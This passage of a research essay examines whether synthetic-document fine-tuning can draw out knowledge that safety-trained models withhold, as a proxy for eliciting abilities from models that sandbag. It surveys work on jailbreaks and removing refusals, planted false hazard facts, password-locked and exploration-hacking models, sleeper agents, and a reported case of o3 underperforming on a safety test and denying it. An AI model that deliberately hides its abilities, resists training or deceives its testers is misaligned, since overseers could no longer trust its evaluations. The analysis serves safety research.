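The main objection is that documents about good conduct were reinforced by the model's other training, which included many earlier accounts of decent behaviour and later demonstrations and rewards that usually agreed with the documents. A document about an assistant that answers everything contradicts thousands of examples in which the model refused. The Qwen3 experiments described earlier suggest that this conflict matters, because the model resisted adopting false beliefs that could hurt the user, even when documents attributed them to its own character.

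The charter experiment doesn't settle whether documents could overcome refusal training. In it, 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, which suggests that documents are far too weak to overcome refusal training, since it consists of examples and rewards. But the examples also came last, whereas in the proposal the documents would. Baines and colleagues' main experiments don't separate the effect of coming last from the effect of being demonstrations, so we can't use them to predict whether the documents or the refusal training would win.

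Models did not fully adopt the character even when the documents and the later training agreed. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This difference persisted after training on good demonstrations and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. It would probably be larger if the documents contradicted a model's safety training.

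## Does the model still give correct answers?

Even if training on the documents made a model answer most harmful requests, a tester would still need to know whether the answers were correct. The documents describe a willing assistant, and nothing in the training favours correct answers over confident wrong ones.

A willing model may answer wrongly because the training damaged its knowledge. It may also make up an answer because it never had the knowledge, or withhold a correct answer it could give, as Khursheed and colleagues' document-trained models sometimes did with arithmetic. A low score is accurate if the model never had the knowledge. In the other two cases, the score understates the original model's capability.

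### Willingness and accuracy

A refused question can't count as a correct answer, so two numbers determine how much of a test the model gets right:

share correct overall = compliance rate × accuracy when answering

Here is an invented example with 200 harmful questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 10 | 160 |
| Answers that are correct | 8 | 96 |
| Compliance rate | 5% | 80% |
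| Accuracy when answering | 80% | 60% |
| Share correct overall | 4% | 48% |

Compliance rises from 5% to 80%, but the model still fails to answer more than half the questions correctly, which measuring compliance alone would not show.

On the other hand, 48% may understate what the training achieved, because a model can't share knowledge it doesn't have. Suppose the model knows 150 of the 200 answers. If none of its 96 correct answers was a lucky guess, it gave 64% of the answers it knows. The other 54 must be among the 40 questions it refused and the 64 it got wrong. Even if it knew the answers to all 40 questions it refused, it still gave wrong answers to at least 14 questions it knew, and making it more willing to answer would not fix those.

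Lucky guesses can raise scores on multiple-choice tests. If each question had four options, random guessing would score about 25%. If the trained model used its knowledge on some of the 160 questions and guessed at random on the rest, about 75 of its 96 correct answers would then come from knowledge and 21 from luck. It would have recovered only about half of what it knows.

The fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% doesn't show that training on the documents made the model worse, because the two figures cover different sets of questions. The safety-trained model answered only ten questions, probably the mildest, which may also be the easiest. After training on the documents, it answered 160. If it still got the same eight of the original ten right, it got 88 of the other 150 right, or 59%, and its accuracy fell only because it attempted harder questions. It might also have become worse at the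 original ten, but the totals aren't enough to tell. The 80% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only ten answers, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%.

To check whether the training made the model's answers less accurate, a tester needs questions that the model will answer both before and after training, such as harmless questions on the same subjects. If the model does worse on ordinary chemistry after the training, it has probably also got worse at dangerous chemistry.

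The equation treats every reply as either an answer or a refusal, but a model may also say that it doesn't know. A tester should count these replies separately, because the training could change how often they occur. A model that learns that assistants answer everything might start inventing answers where it used to say it didn't know, which would raise compliance but make the model less useful.

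### Damage from training on documents

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, uses synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) in its experiments. It did not track the effect on general ability until a reader asked about it. It then ran two standard benchmarks on some of its SDF-trained models, one on following precise instructions and one on academic and professional knowledge, and found that performance had dropped.

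Some of Apollo's models also produced garbled text. These replies usually began normally, but instead of stopping, the model continued with random fragments or something resembling a web page. The rate was between 2% and 10% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and close to zero for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Apollo suspected that models were losing the ability to end a reply because the documents are not laid out as conversations.

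A garbled ending does little harm if a grader needs only the first line of a reply, but it matters more when a model works through a long task with tools. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of a garbled ending, the model would finish all 20 without one only about 36% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found much less damage. After they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false documents about dangerous subjects, its general abilities stayed roughly the same. Its college chemistry score did not fall even when the documents were about making a poison or an illegal drug. The two groups used different models and training methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but a tester can't assume that the training will leave a model's abilities intact.

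Another researcher told Apollo that his team had avoided the loss with a different model by training it on documents before chat training. The team had not yet published the work. A tester could do the same only with access to a version of the model without chat training.

Measuring accuracy also helps to explain a drop in refusals, because general damage to a model can weaken them. Training on the documents about careful work seems to have had this effect in Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment. If compliance with harmful requests rises while scores on harmless questions fall, damage becomes a more likely explanation than a new character. Damage could still explain the rise if those scores hold steady, but only if it were confined to refusals.

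### When documents replace what a model knew

Documents can also teach a model false information about a dangerous subject. Wang and colleagues did this deliberately as a possible defence against misuse, so that anyone who got past the model's refusals would get misleading instructions. The false documents covered four topics: making ricin, making methamphetamine, making a Molotov cocktail, and breaking into a laboratory with the highest level of biological containment.

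The retrained models still refused at first to help with these topics. When the researchers used a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer despite its safety training, the models almost always gave the false information instead of the true information they had learned earlier. With another jailbreak, they gave the false information every time, but that jailbreak did not work on the original model, so the two models' answers can't be compared.

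A tester who simply asked the question would get the wrong answer, but the true information may still have been in the models' parameters. Wang and colleagues note that a little further training can recover knowledge that many other methods were meant to remove, and they suggest testing SDF in the same way. They also leave open whether users could find the errors by comparing answers.

This is a problem for the proposal if its documents state facts as well as describe conduct. For example, a safety-trained model might write a short story in which an assistant tells a character how to make a poison, and make up the recipe to avoid giving a real one. Training on many such stories could make a model more willing to answer questions about poisons but less accurate, because it would also learn the made-up recipes.

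The errors would be hard to notice, because a model that has learned a false recipe from documents would probably repeat it every time and might defend it when challenged. If the model were inventing an answer instead, it might give a different one each time, and a tester who asked again could become suspicious.

An error in one document would probably do little, since SDF depends on many documents that agree with each other. But the models that write these documents tend to repeat details they invent. Apollo once found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data. An invented chemical detail could recur in the same way without anyone planning it.

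Replacing the false recipe with a correct one would defeat the purpose of the method, so the documents would have to leave out the recipe and report only that the assistant answered.

Training on Wang and colleagues' false documents also weakened refusals slightly. The models' score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.9, which they call a small increase in harmfulness. The documents taught the models false facts about weapons and drugs and were not meant to change the assistant's character. A small rise in compliance after training on documents about a permissive assistant could therefore come from the dangerous subject matter.

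### Questions with known answers

Few people have the expertise to judge whether an answer to a harmful request is correct. Researchers often use a language model as the judge instead, but *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear whether the model has enough expertise to do this.

The most direct way to test whether the model still gives correct answers is to ask it questions that experts have already answered. One public set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biosecurity. A program can grade the answers without producing new dangerous text.

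However, Nikolić and colleagues report that safety-trained models treat the WMDP questions as harmless. The researchers had to make models refuse these questions before studying what happened when the refusals stopped. Questions that are safe to publish with their answers are unlikely to be the ones that models refuse most firmly. For more dangerous questions, someone has to keep the answers secret.

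Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise a correct answer, which is easier than producing one. A model may pick the right option in a question about a laboratory technique and still be unable to describe the technique.

The case for the method is strongest for information that only the model can provide, but an answer key can't cover that information. Testers can sometimes check an answer directly. If a model reports an unknown flaw in an operating system, for example, a tester can try it on an isolated computer. But checking an answer about a pathogen might require a dangerous experiment.

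### Harmless questions that a model refuses

Nikolić and colleagues avoided dangerous answers by making models refuse harmless questions. For example, they instructed or trained models to refuse mathematics, then tested them on 1,000 primary-school problems. Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 99% of the problems when instructed and 95.5% after training. They knew how well the original model did on the same problems, so they could measure how much of its ability came back when a jailbreak stopped the refusals.

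They also had a language model rewrite mathematics problems to mention dangerous things without changing the calculation. A problem about apples might become one about bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these because of the safety training it already had. The rewriting might have made the problems harder or less clear, so the researchers made a second version with harmless but equally odd subjects, such as unicorns. They kept only the problems that the model solved in the harmless version.

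They defined the loss of accuracy as a "jailbreak tax":

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when answering) ÷ original accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks, none of which involved training on synthetic documents about an assistant. Some got the model to answer nearly everything and hardly reduced its accuracy. Others got just as many answers but reduced accuracy by up to 92%. Measuring only how often the model complied would therefore have rated a nearly useless method as highly as one that kept almost all of the model's ability.

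The best results also suggest that training a model to refuse mathematics barely reduced its ability to do mathematics. The largest losses in accuracy came from methods that substantially changed the instructions. Training on documents would not change the user's question, so it should avoid those losses, though it could still damage the model.

The formula is less reliable when the model leaves many questions unanswered, because the original accuracy covers every question and the later accuracy covers only those the model answers. In the invented example above, suppose the model would have answered 150 of the 200 questions correctly before it learned to refuse. Its original accuracy is 75%, its accuracy when answering is 60%, and the tax is 20%. But if the 40 questions it still refuses are all ones it would have got wrong, its original accuracy on the other 160 was 94%, and the loss on those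 questions is 36%.

Another weakness is that the refusals are recent and narrow. A model that has just learned to refuse arithmetic may stop refusing it much more easily than it would stop refusing to help with weapons. The rewritten problems do use a model's real safety training, but solving a sum about bombs takes no knowledge of bombs, so a model might solve all of them and still give poor answers to questions about explosives.

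### Invented hazards

Researchers could also test the model on invented facts. For example, they could train it on documents about a fictional resin that gives off a poisonous gas when it touches a fictional solvent. If the model then refused to explain how to make the gas, they could train it on documents about a permissive assistant and check its answers against the invented facts. The correct answers would be useless to anyone outside the experiment, and the model could not have learned them anywhere else.

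The researchers could test what the model knew by asking harmless versions of the same questions. Asking which two products a warehouse must keep apart draws on the same fact as asking how to fill a room with the gas they produce. In the 200-question example, this would give the figure of 150 known answers, which is very hard to get for real hazards.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained this way still gives correct answers. Wang and colleagues came closest. Their models learned false hazardous information from documents and refused to give it until a jailbreak stopped the refusals. This shows that a model can refuse to reveal planted facts it has learned, but the researchers removed the refusals with a jailbreak rather than with more documents.

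The test would depend on whether the model had really learned the invented facts, and Slocum and colleagues found that SDF does not always achieve this. Facts planted this way also tend to be unusually prominent, so they may be easier to elicit than something a model read a few times in pretraining. A model might not regard an imaginary gas as dangerous, and so might answer questions about it even before the training meant to make it willing. The documents about a permissive assistant could also interfere with what the model had learned from the documents about the resin. This would look like a failure of willingness or memory, although the order of training caused it.

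### Models that already refuse and state falsehoods

Some models already withhold correct answers that are publicly available. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used two Qwen3 models to test ways of getting truthful answers. The models often refused or made false claims, but they sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently had some of the knowledge.

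The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 on which the larger Qwen3 model was least accurate. They used ten to adjust their techniques and the other 90 for the test, with more than 1,500 reference facts. They asked each question ten times. Another model first classified each reply as a refusal or not. If it wasn't a refusal, the grading model checked which facts the reply stated correctly, contradicted or left out.

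The separate scores matter because a model can stop refusing and still give the party's line, as Khursheed and colleagues' abliterated Qwen model did.

After Casademunt and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, the proportion of censored facts it recovered rose from 26% to 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have known them already. This is good evidence that training can bring out correct answers without supplying them. It is weaker evidence for the proposal, because the examples showed an assistant being honest, while synthetic documents would only describe how an assistant behaves.

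The 73% figure combines ten replies to each question. A fact counted as recovered if the replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it, so one correct mention could be enough. Someone who asked only once would learn less and would have to work out which statements to believe. None of the techniques eliminated false answers.

Some of the best techniques seemed to work by making it harder for the models to hide information, without making them more inclined to be honest. Even training on an ordinary set of conversations made the models' answers more truthful, but they became less truthful when the training used the same questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model.

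The censored models could also recognise many of their own false answers. When told that an answer came from another model and asked whether it was true, the Qwen models did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these topics. Asking them directly whether they had just said something false was less reliable. The smaller model said it had done so more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

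A tester without an answer key could use this kind of check to find suspicious answers, as long as the model still retained the correct information. If training on false documents had replaced that information, the model would probably rate its own wrong answer as correct.

Using censored models as a test has problems. The reference facts come from GPT-4.1 mini. A different model checked them, but both models could make the same mistake or omit the same fact. A low score can also reflect limited knowledge rather than censorship. The smaller Qwen3 model scored lower than the larger one, and Casademunt and colleagues could not tell whether it was more heavily censored or just less capable.

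Censorship also differs from safety training. Developers mostly train models to decline questions about weapons, whereas the Qwen models often answer political questions with falsehoods, which may make it harder to get correct answers from them. But Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that the censorship may be fairly weak, since simple changes to the prompt reduced it even in much larger models. Documents that worked on questions about Tiananmen might therefore fail on questions about pathogens.

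## What can this show about models that hide their abilities?

A censored model that states a falsehood it could recognise as false is close to one that sandbags, because it has the right answer and hides it. Stastny chose refusals as a stand-in for sandbagging for a similar reason. Whether training on documents could teach us anything about sandbagging depends on how similar these behaviours are to it.

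### From refusal to sandbagging

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* deals with sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Developers usually worry about the opposite problem, that training will make a model too good at earning high scores. A sandbagging model might hide its skill at planning attacks during a test for dangerous capabilities so that its developer doesn't restrict it. It might also do poor safety research, or fail to report another model's misbehaviour when that is its job.

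A model could do badly on a task because it is hiding an ability or because it deliberately failed to learn one. A refusal resembles only the first case.

If developers have good examples, they can train sandbagging away. Suppose a model plays chess badly and they train it to imitate a grandmaster's moves. Redwood Research argues that, on similar positions, its play should then reach at least this level:

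performance after training ≥ the lower of (quality of the examples, model's ability to imitate them)

If the model still plays worse than the grandmaster, it probably could not play that well before. If it matches the grandmaster, it may have been hiding even better play.

Sometimes there are no good examples to train on, as when a model can identify a flaw in Linux that nobody else has found. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but it can only reinforce behavior that appears in the model's attempts. A model could deliberately leave the flaw out of every attempt, so that training would never reward using it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. If the model used the flaw by mistake once in a million attempts on average, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100,000 attempts.

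The argument for studying refusals puts these points together:

1. A sandbagging model knows the right answer and withholds it.
2. Its developers may have no right answer to train on, and rewarding good attempts may not produce one.
3. A safety-trained model also withholds answers it knows.
4. Researchers can keep the right answers out of its training and use them only for grading, which puts them in the same position as developers who have none.
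5. A method that gets right answers from the refusing model under this rule is therefore worth trying on a sandbagging one.

This is a reason to try the method on sandbagging models, but not a reason to expect it to work on them.

### Why not build a model that sandbags?

Researchers already train models to show a problem they want to study, and call them model organisms. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built some that hid their abilities (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*). Each gave strong answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers could therefore measure a model's abilities with the password, then see how much of that performance they could recover by training the model without it.

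They tried this on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one contains less information. Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked other subjects, even those locked with a different password.

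Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked models improved beyond that model's level but often stayed far below what they could do with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. Training with rewards alone recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors, as long as the locked model's poor answers were sometimes right. It worked less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem.

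Greenblatt and colleagues saw several reasons why real hidden abilities might be harder to bring out than the ones they had trained models to hide. Their models could follow a simple rule about the password. They had also practised the strong answers during training, which probably made those answers easier to bring out. When the researchers built the password lock into very small models from the start of training instead of adding it later, unlocking them took two to four times as much data.

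Redwood Research takes this worry further, pointing out that password-locked models can recover strong performance after memorising a few weak answers, even though those answers show little of the recovered ability. Simple probes can detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, and ordinary further training can remove the triggered behaviour from small ones. Real sandbagging may be just as easy to remove, or it may be more deeply ingrained than the behaviour trained into these models. Refusal is an appealing stand-in for sandbagging because developers have already trained it deeply into their models, so researchers don't have to add a lock of their own.

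It is uncertain how firmly refusals are ingrained. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning undid safety training. In Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment, documents about careful work weakened refusals. When researchers have demonstrations, a refusal may be no harder to remove than a password lock. The proposal is a harder test mainly because it doesn't allow demonstrations.

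In a later study at the UK AI Security Institute, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. The second team classified only one model correctly when it could not train the models, and two when it could. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the honest models, so a rise in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

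Taylor and colleagues also tried anti-refusal training, which neither removed the sandbagging nor helped to detect it. This counts against the analogy, because it suggests that training can make a model willing to comply without removing a hidden limit on its performance. They also warn that anti-refusal training aimed only at open refusals might teach a model to underperform quietly instead. However, their models had learned to imitate a weaker model and were not refusing anything.

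Other models have resisted reinforcement learning more successfully than the password-locked ones did. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained reasoning models to follow a strategy of deliberately doing badly on biosecurity or AI research tasks. The models kept their scores low through reinforcement learning meant to raise them, while still doing well on related tasks. The hidden abilities quickly returned once the researchers trained the models to imitate harmless worked examples. Good demonstrations have thus restored hidden abilities in all three studies, while results without demonstrations have varied with how the researchers made the model.

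The way researchers train a model also affects how easily others can find its hidden behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues built 54 small models using seven training techniques and examined them with tools that read a model's internal activity. The tools were less capable than earlier work had suggested, and their success depended strongly on the training technique. Their success still varied a great deal after the researchers accounted for how strongly each model showed the hidden behaviour.

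Some purpose-built models reveal their training in their outputs. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined models trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. About 15% of their completions mentioned the system or its invented developer, sometimes in response to prompts unrelated to AI. A model that began sandbagging by itself would have no such documents to repeat. Arcadia Alignment also argues that this kind of training damages models more generally. A commenter called most of the evidence for that claim weak, but agreed that the planted traits were too prominent for a good test of auditing.

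Building model organisms may still be useful. *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot*, a comment on how to choose research problems, argues that artificial problems will tend to be more useful than present-day ones that resemble future problems. Future systems may understand their situation and work against the people testing them, which would make them quite different from current ones. Researchers can try to build those features into a model organism, whereas they have to study refusals as they already occur.

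### Secrets with known answers

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information without admitting they had it. One gave advice that suited a user of a particular gender but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data, and a third followed a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing it.

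The researchers first checked that the models had the information. For example, they asked the gender model questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. It did far better than the original model and about as well as a model that had been told the gender. They then gave a smaller language model the output of various techniques and asked it to guess the secret.

The techniques that worked best overall had the secretive model continue a reply that the researchers had begun. Reading the model's internal activity also helped, but less. These results fit the idea that concealment can depend on how a reply starts.

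A model that denies knowing something is closer to a sandbagging model than one that openly refuses to answer is. But each of these models hid one piece of information at a time, whereas a dangerous ability involves much more than one fact. Two of the three also learned their secrets from only a few hundred examples, mixed with unrelated conversations. The censored Qwen models hide more, and their developer trained them to do it for its own purposes, so they are probably a better natural example of concealment than these models or refusals.

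### Does the analogy hold?

A tester who gets a refusal knows that the model may be withholding something, but one who gets a plausible wrong answer may not suspect sandbagging. During training, a grader can recognise and penalise a refusal without knowing the right answer, but may reward a wrong answer if they don't know the right one.

The best reply is that Stastny's project concerns what to do once a developer suspects sandbagging, not how to detect it. Redwood Research doubts that developers could get conclusive evidence of sandbagging anyway, and considers training the main defence. The project also requires correct answers, so a model that stops refusing but gives wrong answers counts as a failure. This restores only some of the difficulty, because researchers can still track refusals and adjust the documents until they fall.

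A refusal also need not be strategic. A model that sandbags in the full sense performs badly to achieve something, such as avoiding retraining. A safety-trained model may refuse simply because training has made refusal the most likely response to certain requests. Documents that change this habit might not change a sandbagging model's goal.

Much of the existing work on sandbagging has the same weakness, which is that researchers induced the behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming, notes that the paper that introduced the term "sandbagging" used a system prompt telling the model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might provide dangerous information. *Propensities Please* put 13 open-weight reasoning models in situations that might tempt them to hide misbehaviour from their testers, found none that reliably did so, and had to create such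 models by prompting and fine-tuning. But natural cases may exist. Cywiński and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied it.

The better defence of studying refusals is that training might not need to address why a model withholds an answer, only make the model more likely to give it than withhold it. This is a stronger argument than saying that the alternatives are also flawed. Redwood Research distinguishes a model's general decision about whether to sandbag from its decision about a particular kind of input, and worries that training on examples will change only the second. Documents about a character are at least aimed at something general. If they made a model answer questions on subjects they never mentioned, that would be some evidence of a general change, though in a habit rather than a goal.

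The analogy is weakest on resistance to training. According to Jang and colleagues, exploration hacking requires a model to know it is in training, tend to reason strategically, work out a plan, act on it, and keep to it as training changes the model. Refusing a request requires none of this. Jang and colleagues found that leading models could reason explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, but did not tend to act on that reasoning.

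A model that refuses requests can stall reinforcement learning without intending to, just as a model that deliberately hides its abilities can. If it refuses on every attempt, there are no correct answers to reward. The similarity is only partial, because an ordinary refusing model may answer when someone rewords a request, while a strategic model would try not to.

Training on documents doesn't depend on the model's own attempts, so a model couldn't defeat it by making poor ones. It could still learn what the documents say about assistants and keep withholding answers. *Propensities Please* raises the possibility that very advanced models will reject planted beliefs that seem too convenient, or resist the fine-tuning itself. An experiment on refusals would probably not reveal either behavior, since a safety-trained model has no obvious reason to protect its refusals from a developer.

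### What success and failure would mean

If training on synthetic documents alone made a safety-trained model correctly answer most of the harmful questions it could answer, and training on control documents did not, researchers could conclude that describing a character can bring out knowledge that deliberate training had suppressed. They would then have good reason to try the method on a model they suspected of sandbagging. If that model's scores stayed the same, they still could not rule out that it was hiding abilities.

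In the discussion of *Three types of model organism*, one contributor distinguishes worst-case models, which are meant to show how hard a problem could get, from models meant to resemble a real case. A safety-trained model is not a worst case for sandbagging, because it doesn't scheme to withhold answers. Training that makes it willing to answer harmful requests therefore might not work on a model that does scheme.

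Failure would be more directly discouraging. If good documents can't overcome an open refusal that the model has no stake in keeping, they probably won't overcome a hidden one that it has a stake in keeping. An exception may be a model that sandbags because of a belief, such as that a high score will lead to restrictions, since documents may change a belief more easily than a trained habit.

*Propensities Please* used such documents to make sandbagging easier to see. In the sandbagging experiment described earlier, the researchers had prompted the model to conceal a goal. Before training, it often answered well because it doubted that the test was about dangerous capabilities. The documents removed this doubt, which widened the gap between its behaviour in that test and in the plain version of the task. The researchers could then see what the model was hiding without having to persuade it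 to stop.

A wide gap is evidence of sandbagging, but a model could still be sandbagging without one, because it may not have believed the documents or the scenario may have given it too little reason to do badly. A failure to change refusals would be ambiguous in the same way. *Propensities Please* also found that training on documents could damage a model's reasoning and distort its behaviour in alignment tests, even when its scores on ability tests hardly changed. The researchers had to add another training step to prevent this.

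Comparing documents with the other approaches on Stastny's list would be more informative than testing documents alone. If training a model only to state its willingness worked as well as documents, a different start to the reply would be enough, and the model wouldn't need a new character. If a few correct answers worked where documents failed, the result would match what researchers have found with password-locked models, but it would help only developers who can obtain such answers.

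A good result from using another model's judgement would be the hardest to apply to sandbagging. The judge may know the answers to many harmful questions, but it would need another way to check an answer that only the sandbagging model knew. Documents and statements of willingness don't require anyone to know the answer, so a good result with either would be easier to apply.

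## What protects a model whose refusals can be trained away?

A method that brings out answers a model withholds would be as useful to someone planning harm as to a tester. Refusals do not reliably survive further training by someone who controls a model's weights (its parameters).

If training on synthetic documents were enough by itself to remove a model's refusals, it would add little to the problem for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many of these models.

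Training on synthetic documents could matter more for models that stay on a developer's servers. Some developers let customers fine-tune these models and can check the training data customers submit. The proposed documents contain no harmful requests or answers, so a check that looked only for those would miss the documents. The developer would also have to test how the model behaved after training. But this concern is an inference, since nobody has shown that documents alone can remove refusals.

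Even if synthetic documents could make a model willing to answer harmful requests, they would not teach it anything about weapons. A willing model can reveal only what it has learned or can find, so developers can also protect a model by limiting what it learns.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text with material related to biological threats removed. The strict version of the filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms typical of papers on the subject, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restore the harmless ones.

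The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, which are harmless in themselves but cover related knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gave the right answer 46% of the time, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

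The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. By contrast, circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up, soon failed under further training, even when that training used only Wikipedia articles. Training on those articles did not improve the filtered models' scores.

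The filtered models withstood further training on 300 million tokens, which is far more than earlier defences had withstood but only about 0.05% of the text originally used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. In EleutherAI's post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, they describe the models as resistant to tampering but say they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

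A later result makes filtering look weaker. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. It then measured how much further training on medical papers a filtered model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. The largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens. When it was also trained during pretraining to predict some of the removed documents badly, it needed about 2.1 million, which is about 20 times as much but still a tiny amount of text.

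The two studies are hard to compare because they covered different subjects and used models of different sizes, and because a model may learn to predict the wording of medical papers well before it can answer questions about them. Both suggest that filtering makes dangerous knowledge harder to restore, but their estimates differ on how much harder.

Filtering also has to be thorough. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that removing text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's ability in biology. Removing more documents would also discard harmless text because,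 as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes, unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

### What filtering cannot stop

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

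This limit matters less if the information is easy to find, because a person who can look it up gains little from having a model repeat it. The limit could even be useful, because a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model and give trusted users a version that can consult a restricted database.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding synthetic documents to the training data. Following Wang and colleagues, they had a model rewrite thousands of biology papers to include errors. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately failed to give the models coherent false beliefs, which fits the evidence that synthetic documents work best when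 they agree with one another.

Filtering pretraining data seems to work much less well for reducing a model's willingness to answer harmful requests than for removing dangerous knowledge. In two other studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, researchers removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and after safety training the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can try to comply with a harmful request without knowing any such facts. If so, removing stories about permissive assistants from pretraining data probably wouldn't protect a model's refusals, even though Tice and colleagues found that text about AI has effects that last through later training.

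### Teaching a model to check itself

Dangerous knowledge can also follow from harmless knowledge. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented a medical world to test this in *Beyond Safe Data*. They classified a warning that a drug causes heart failure as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but classified naming a drug to someone who wanted to cause heart failure as unsafe.

Researchers removed all training text that led from a harmful outcome to the drug that causes it. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43% of requests for such drugs, apparently by working backward from what it had learned about drugs' side effects. When they removed every mention of a harmful outcome, the rate fell to almost zero, but accuracy on safe questions also fell, from 73% to 54%.

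One proposal is to leave the side effects in and insert a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage of pretraining text. The model then learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if that text is unsafe. In the invented world, this lowered the rate to about 2% and kept accuracy on safe questions at 75%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained in the same way on real web text, recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that learned to make these judgements only after pretraining.

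The method protected the model much better when the developer controlled how the model ran and could add a few safety examples to any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the model complied with 7% of harmful requests with those controls and 79.5% without them. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were zero with the controls and about 21% without them. The method might therefore help a developer who offers fine-tuning on its own servers, but it does little for open weights. Li and colleagues did not test it against training on documents about an assistant's character.

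### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers who need it. A developer could train one model for them and another for the public, but training several leading models would be extremely expensive.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, confine knowledge of each dangerous subject to a small removable module inside a single model. Virology text, for example, always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the shared part of the model. Ordinary text trains the shared part, occasionally with a module switched on so that the model works well with or without it. Deleting the virology module should remove most of what the model learned from the virology text.

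To measure what is left, they compare the model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

compute ratio = training after which the ordinary model does equally well ÷ ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 0.5 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training.

In a model with 800 million parameters, the researchers used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. By switching modules on and off, they closely matched five separately filtered models using a fifth of the computation. When half the training data had no subject labels, the method did better than filtering, with an average ratio of 0.60 on the subjects the models were meant to lack, compared with 0.85 for filtered models. A filter misses unlabelled virology text, but the researchers think that in the modular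 model this text mostly trains the module that already handles virology.

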